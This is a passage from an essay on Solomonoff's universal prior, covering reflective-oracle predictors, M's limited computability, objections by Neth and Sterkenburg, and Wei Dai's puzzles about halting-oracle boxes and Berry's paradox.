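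Comparing M with a hybrid forecaster, which copies M's forecasts of the tosses and gives the frequentist's answers about the types, may not repair the argument. Both would make the same forecast for every toss, so any bound on M's total excess would apply to the types alone. But dominance covers only forecasters in M's mixture, and the hybrid may not be one of them. As Sterkenburg explains, a program can only approximate M's forecasts in the limit, and it can't compute how close its current approximation is.

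### Reflective oracles

Kusum's predictor makes this repair possible. It is hard to find a class of hypotheses whose best predictor is simple enough for other hypotheses in the same class to use. Adding an ordinary halting oracle doesn't help, because the best predictor for programs with that oracle needs a stronger oracle, and the same problem recurs with each stronger oracle.

A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can toss coins and consult the same oracle, such as whether a program outputs 1 with probability above p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. This removes the contradiction behind Putnam's argument. For example, a program could query the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the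 time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the random answer is allowed. If a program might never stop, the oracle also reassigns the probability of never stopping to the outputs 0 or 1, so every hypothesis becomes a proper probability distribution.

With such an oracle, one can build a predictor that belongs to the class, dominates every hypothesis in it, and makes forecasts that a program with the oracle can compute. Any forecaster that modifies those forecasts by a computable recipe is then also in the class. Kusum shows that on every sequence, the forecaster's total loss is lower than the predictor's by at most the length of the recipe plus a constant.

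Kusum doesn't discuss Dai's coins, but the argument applies to them directly. The hybrid copies the predictor on tosses and answers "0.9 for the side that came up" on types. The toss losses cancel, so on the answers that Dai scores, the reflective predictor loses at most a constant more than the frequentist rule, whatever the machine does. The commenter's claim about malicious universes is therefore true of this predictor.

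Kusum uses the comparison to show that the predictor learns partial models. Suppose a computable rule gives lower and upper limits for the probability of the next bit, which can be 0 and 1 where the rule makes no prediction. The comparison forecaster copies the predictor's forecast if it lies between the limits and otherwise uses the nearest limit. If the true probability always lies within the limits, each such adjustment reduces the expected loss. The total reduction is bounded, so the predictor can't stray far outside the limits for long. If the description and the constant total 20 bits, the expected number of forecasts more than 0.1 outside the limits is at most 693.

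Repeated bits, where both limits equal the previous bit at even positions, are one special case, and rules that give exact probabilities are another. Lattimore and colleagues asked whether the normalised M learns probabilistic rules as well as deterministic ones. Kusum's theorem answers the corresponding question for the reflective predictor, but Kusum states that the question about ordinary M remains open. An appendix extends the theorem to events over the next few bits. "The toss will match the type" is such an event, so the probability that the reflective predictor gives it, before seeing the toss, approaches 0.9 for any machine.

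The predictor is also calibrated on every sequence, in a stronger sense than the frequentist's pooled 90%. Suppose we weight all forecasts between 0.6 and 0.7, giving less weight to those near the ends of the range. If their total weight grows without limit, the weighted share that come true eventually lies within that range or arbitrarily close to it. Otherwise, a forecaster that copied the predictor but shifted those forecasts in the right direction would gain an unlimited advantage over it, violating the bound. However, Kusum's weights depend only on the stated probability, so in Dai's game the result would pool forecasts about tosses with forecasts about types.

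## Is the universal prior the ideal?

Nobody can compute M's probabilities, though the guarantees described so far assume they are available. This is one reason to doubt that M is the standard for learning from experience. Another is that M leaves out some hypotheses that a sensible person might come to believe.

### Approximating M

You can approximate M(x) by running every program side by side and adding 2^(−program length) to a running total whenever one has printed x. The total never falls, and it eventually gets as close to M(x) as you like. But you can't compute how close it is at any moment, because a short program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may print x on the next one. Mathematicians call functions like M semi-computable.

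Forecasts are harder to approximate. The probability that the next coin is head-biased is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), which can go up or down as both totals rise. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no program can approximate this ratio from below. If one could, we could build a machine that makes head-biased coins until the program shows that M gives the next head-biased coin a probability above 1/2, then makes one tail-biased coin and goes back to head-biased ones. The machine is computable, so M's forecasts must converge to its sequence. But the machine makes infinitely many tail-biased coins, and before each one M gives a head-biased coin a probability above 1/2, which is a contradiction.

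M's forecasts are only limit-computable. A program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right value, but a later guess may be worse than an earlier one. Anyone who wants to bet has to stop at some guess. If a program decides when to stop, the resulting forecaster is computable, and by the diagonal argument there is a computable machine it never learns to predict. If no program can decide when to stop, the approximations don't give the bettor a computable way to use M.

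A commenter on *Frequentist Magic vs. Bayesian Magic* suggested using the busy beaver numbers to get around the problem. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting Turing machine with n states takes, so a machine with n states that runs longer will never stop. Knowing BB(n) would therefore settle which machines of that size halt. But no program can compute BB(n) for every n, and the numbers quickly become too large to use. Another commenter reported that BB(10) exceeds 3^^^3, a tower of exponents containing more than seven trillion 3s.

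### A dilemma, and Dai's reply

According to one comment on this subject, we could use the universal prior M only if physics contained uncomputable processes that we could harness, which is exactly the situation in which M doesn't always work.

One of the two conditions can hold without the other. With a halting oracle, you could compute M as accurately as you liked by asking whether the running total ever passes a given value. M would then work as promised on any computable coin machine, but to rely on it you would have to know that the machine had no oracle of its own. M would also no longer be the best method available to you, since you could use the oracle to predict coins that follow Omega, on which M barely beats chance.

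Dai replied in the comments that uncomputability shouldn't count against M. Dai argued that M works so well that our actual prior is probably uncomputable too, and that decision theory has to allow for this. Dai suggested that an agent could choose the option it can prove, or heuristically believes, to have the highest expected payoff, without calculating the payoffs. This suggestion is better than the inference about our actual prior, which is weak because the evidence that M works well comes from theorems rather than use.

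In the coin example, if the player learns each coin's type, M loses at most about 20 bits on an endless run of head-biased coins, given the 20-bit program from before. M loses at least 0.152 bits each time it gives "tail-biased" a probability above 0.1, so this can happen at most about 131 times. You can prove this limit without computing any of M's forecasts. But in general you can't prove that the current coin isn't one of those exceptions, so you would have to rely on judgement there.

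Dai (2009) had already described the idea in a mailing-list discussion, *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*. Someone who thinks the next symbol has a 1/BB(100) probability of being 0, and who would receive BB(101) for guessing 0 correctly, can see that the bet is worth more than 1 without knowing either number. Dai later noticed a similar idea in Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the change is an improvement. Dai wanted such a machine to act on likely improvements too, but that would require a theory of uncertainty about mathematics, which Dai admitted not having.

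### Approximations that disagree

In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) doubts that anyone can have an uncomputable prior. Neth's main argument concerns two standard defences of M. When critics say that M depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine, defenders answer that any two versions of M dominate each other, so their forecasts converge with probability 1 by a 1962 theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. When critics say that M is uncomputable, defenders answer that we can use computable approximations.

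Neth argues that you can't rely on both answers. By the diagonal argument, every computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, in which case the convergence theorem no longer applies. As a crude example, suppose one forecaster treats each coin's type as a fair coin flip, while another gives some weight to "always head-biased". During an endless run of head-biased coins, the second becomes nearly certain that the run will continue forever, while the first still gives that probability zero. Neth cites a general result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one forecaster gives positive probability to something another rules out, it must also give positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as they see the same evidence.

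Requiring all acceptable approximations to rule out the same sequences would add an assumption about the world that goes beyond computability, and M was attractive because it needed no such assumption.

The result shows that agreement isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't show that two sensible approximations would disagree about ordinary coins. Any approximation worth using will detect a long run of head-biased coins. Sterkenburg notes that full versions of M also disagree forever on some sequences, although each version assigns probability zero to encountering such a sequence.

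A defender could say that the approximations only help the agent calculate, and that its prior is still M. Neth grants that this would escape the dilemma, but thinks that a physical agent can plausibly represent and act on only a computable prior. Dai's reply faces the same difficulty. However much a computable agent reasons about M, its prior is computable if a prior is whatever the agent's bets reveal, but its prior can be M if a prior can be a standard that the agent tries to reason towards.

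Sterkenburg questions whether M is much use even as a standard. M was a way around Putnam's proof that no computable method finds every computable pattern. Unlike the computable distributions, the semi-computable ones include one that dominates all the others. But the forecasts derived from M aren't semi-computable. If we accept every limit-computable forecaster as a legitimate method, Putnam's argument applies again with a halting oracle in place of an ordinary computer, and so on at every higher level. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method. Dropping the computability requirement doesn't justify using M either, because a weighted average of all computable probability distributions would also learn every computable pattern, and its probabilities, unlike M's, add up to 1.

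Solomonoff called M a "gold standard" that practical methods could approximate. Sterkenburg objects that any computable method, however bad, approximates M under some choice of universal machine and time limit. Advice to approximate M therefore rules out no computable method until somebody defends a particular machine. Sterkenburg also doubts that M justifies a preference for simplicity. M's guarantee comes from dominance, and one can define the same family of priors by feeding universal machines biased random bits, which makes a program's probability depend on more than its length.

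These objections are strongest against the idea of using M as a guide to building a learner. They mostly don't affect the comparison in Dai's puzzle, which only requires some fixed, reasonable universal machine. But they also make M look less necessary there. A computable forecaster that treats the share of head-biased coins as unknown already beats the frequentist rule whenever the share is steady and isn't one half.

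### The halting box

Dai's other worry predates the coin puzzle. Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagines aliens who tell us that some laws of physics are uncomputable. They sell sealed black boxes, which they say are halting oracles that answer one question per hour. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong. People want to buy the boxes, but the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids it. The AI uses the universal prior, so it assigns halting oracles a probability of zero and attributes the sample's success to chance.

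The argument has three premises:

1. A box answers halting questions, and every answer that anyone manages to check is correct.
2. A reasonable person who saw enough of this would come to believe that the box is a halting oracle.
3. An agent whose hypotheses are all computable can never come to believe it.

Dai concludes that M doesn't fully capture our intuitive notion of induction.

The first premise is possible, but some of the box's answers are harder to check than others. You can confirm that a program halts by running it and waiting, but running it can never confirm that it runs forever, so you need a proof for that.

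That matters for the second premise, because any finite record of answers also has a computable explanation. The box could contain a list of answers prepared in advance, or it could run each program for some enormous number of steps, N, and answer "runs forever" if the program hasn't halted. If you can guess N, you can detect the second kind of box by giving it a program that counts to N + 1 and then halts. You know this program halts, even if nobody could wait for it to finish, so you know that "runs forever" is wrong. But N could always be larger than any value you've tried, so no finite series of tests can establish that the box is an oracle.

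Believing in the oracle could still be reasonable. Suppose someone initially gives the oracle a probability of one in a million and spreads the rest over impostors, with 1/2 for the most obvious, 1/4 for the next, and so on. Once tests have eliminated the first 20 impostors, those remaining have a combined weight of about one in a million, and the oracle's probability is about one half. After 30 it is about 99.9%. The tests never prove that the oracle is genuine, but the surviving impostors become more and more contrived. This works only because the oracle had some probability to begin with, and a person who started from zero would always move on to the next impostor.

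The third premise, that M is in this position, is right in the sense that M's mixture contains no hypothesis that the box will be right about every program. But the AI in the story is wrong to attribute the box's record to chance. If the scientists ask about programs in numerical order, the answers form the same halting sequence as the coins did earlier, and M loses very little in predicting it. M would soon assign high probability to nearly every answer being correct, based on computable hypotheses that fit the record so far.

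Yudkowsky made a general version of this reply in the 2009 discussion. He argued that using M doesn't require assuming that the universe is computable. M is meant to do as well as any computable way of reasoning about the universe, including reasoning about things the reasoner believes to be uncomputable. If a person who trusts the box is computable, that person's forecasts are already in M's mixture, and M's total log loss can exceed theirs by at most a constant. Dai agreed that such a person couldn't beat M in a prediction game, but asked what would happen if people added uncomputable devices to their own thinking. Abram Demski, another participant, pointed out that some uncomputable distributions dominate M, so Yudkowsky's defence gives no reason to prefer M to them.

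The AI can predict what the box will say without believing that it is an oracle. Demski wanted a prior that would explicitly recognise a halting oracle, given enough evidence, and M can't do this however well it predicts. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Dai wrote that an agent maximising expected utility with a prior like M could never realise that the prior was wrong. That is true in the sense that no amount of evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis the agent doesn't have. But it may not matter for the decision in the story, because if the benefits of owning a box show up in things the AI can observe, the AI can learn to forecast them about as well as its human clients can.

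### From forecasts to bets

Dai looked for cases in which the missing belief would lead to worse decisions. The first was an uncomputable opponent that always picks the symbol to which M assigns the lower probability. M guesses wrong every time, while someone who always guesses 0 is right infinitely often. Yudkowsky answered that M's log loss would stay within a constant of a fair coin's. Both were right, because a prediction that leans very slightly the wrong way adds almost nothing to log loss but loses a full point when one counts correct guesses.

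Yudkowsky asked whether such failures required an adversary more powerful than the forecaster. Dai offered an example without one, in which a sequence consists of BB(1) ones, a zero, BB(2) ones, a zero, BB(4) ones, a zero, and so on. In each round you bet on 0 or 1. Betting on 0 pays 1 if a zero comes, and betting on 1 always pays 2^(−100). After the first few rounds, a person who knows the sequence should always bet on 1, because the zeros are extremely rare and no computable method can find them.

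An agent that bets according to M does worse. It bets on 0 whenever M gives a zero a probability above 2^(−100). This happens at any position that is easy to describe from what came before, such as the point where the current run is twice as long as the last one, but the zero doesn't come there. Once the numbers are large, the zero's true position takes more than 100 further bits to describe, so the agent is betting on 1 when the zero arrives. It makes similar mistakes after every zero and falls behind without limit.

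Each mistake causes a loss of only about 10^(−30), and the person has the advantage of knowing the sequence. But the example still shows that M's guarantee about log loss doesn't apply to every kind of decision, even though "always bet on 1" is a computable strategy.

### One level up

An obvious repair is to extend M's mixture to every program that can consult a halting oracle. The new prior dominates M, so it never does worse than M by more than a constant. It also learns to predict coin flips that follow the halting problem or Omega, and it can come to believe that the aliens' box is a halting oracle.

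Dai had already seen why a prior over programs with a halting oracle isn't enough. Those programs can't solve their own halting problem. If the aliens came back with a box that solved it, the new prior would give that box a probability of zero. The same failure would recur with each stronger prior.

Dai then tried to cover the whole ladder at once by measuring an object's complexity as the length of its shortest description in the language of set theory, even if no computer could produce the object from that description. With an alphabet of n symbols, a description of length l would contribute n^(−l) to the object's prior weight. This prior allows for all the oracles on the ladder. But it gives probability zero to a device that correctly decides every statement of set theory, because set theory can't define truth for its own statements and so has no finite description of the device. Dai thought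 such a device very unlikely but not impossible. That left three possibilities: no formal system can capture induction, nobody has found the right one yet, or our intuition is mistaken.

Dai's 2009 post generalises the problem with an argument modelled on Berry's paradox, which concerns phrases like "the smallest number not definable in under twelve words". For any probability distribution P over the whole numbers, let x be the smallest number to which P gives a probability below 1/3^^^3. Such a number must exist because the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. This definition of x is short, at least if P is easy to define. If things with short descriptions should have a reasonable prior probability, x should have a probability much higher than 1/3^^^3, so P can't be the universal prior.

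For example, if P gives the number n a probability of 2^(−n), the smallest number with a probability below one in a thousand is 10. A program can find this smallest number for any computable P, so M gives it a reasonable probability. No program can do this for M itself. Approximating M from below can show that a number's probability is above the threshold, but never that it is below.

Demski questioned whether description length alone should determine a prior. Dai answered with a version of the argument that requires only dominance. For each n, let x be the smallest number to which P gives a probability below 1/3^^^n. A new distribution P′ gives that x a probability of 1/3^n and gives every other number a fixed multiple of its probability under P. On the chosen numbers, P′ exceeds P by a factor that grows without limit, so P doesn't dominate P′. In a hierarchy where each language can define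 truth for those below it, P′ can be defined at most one level above the language that defines P.

Demski suspected that the paradox shares its solution, whatever that is, with the older paradoxes of self-reference, and that a good theory might be subject to it and still explain why that is acceptable. Yudkowsky's reply could be such an explanation, because no computable person can exploit the gap. You might give a probability of one in a million to "the aliens will show us M's x", but you couldn't use this to forecast any particular digits, and if the aliens showed you a number, you would have no general way to check that it was x. Dai wasn't satisfied, because people can hold beliefs in forms that they can't compute and can sometimes act on them, as with the bet on BB(101). The argument does refute any claim that M covers every possibility, but it applies equally to every other prior that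 someone can define, so it can't be used to choose a replacement.
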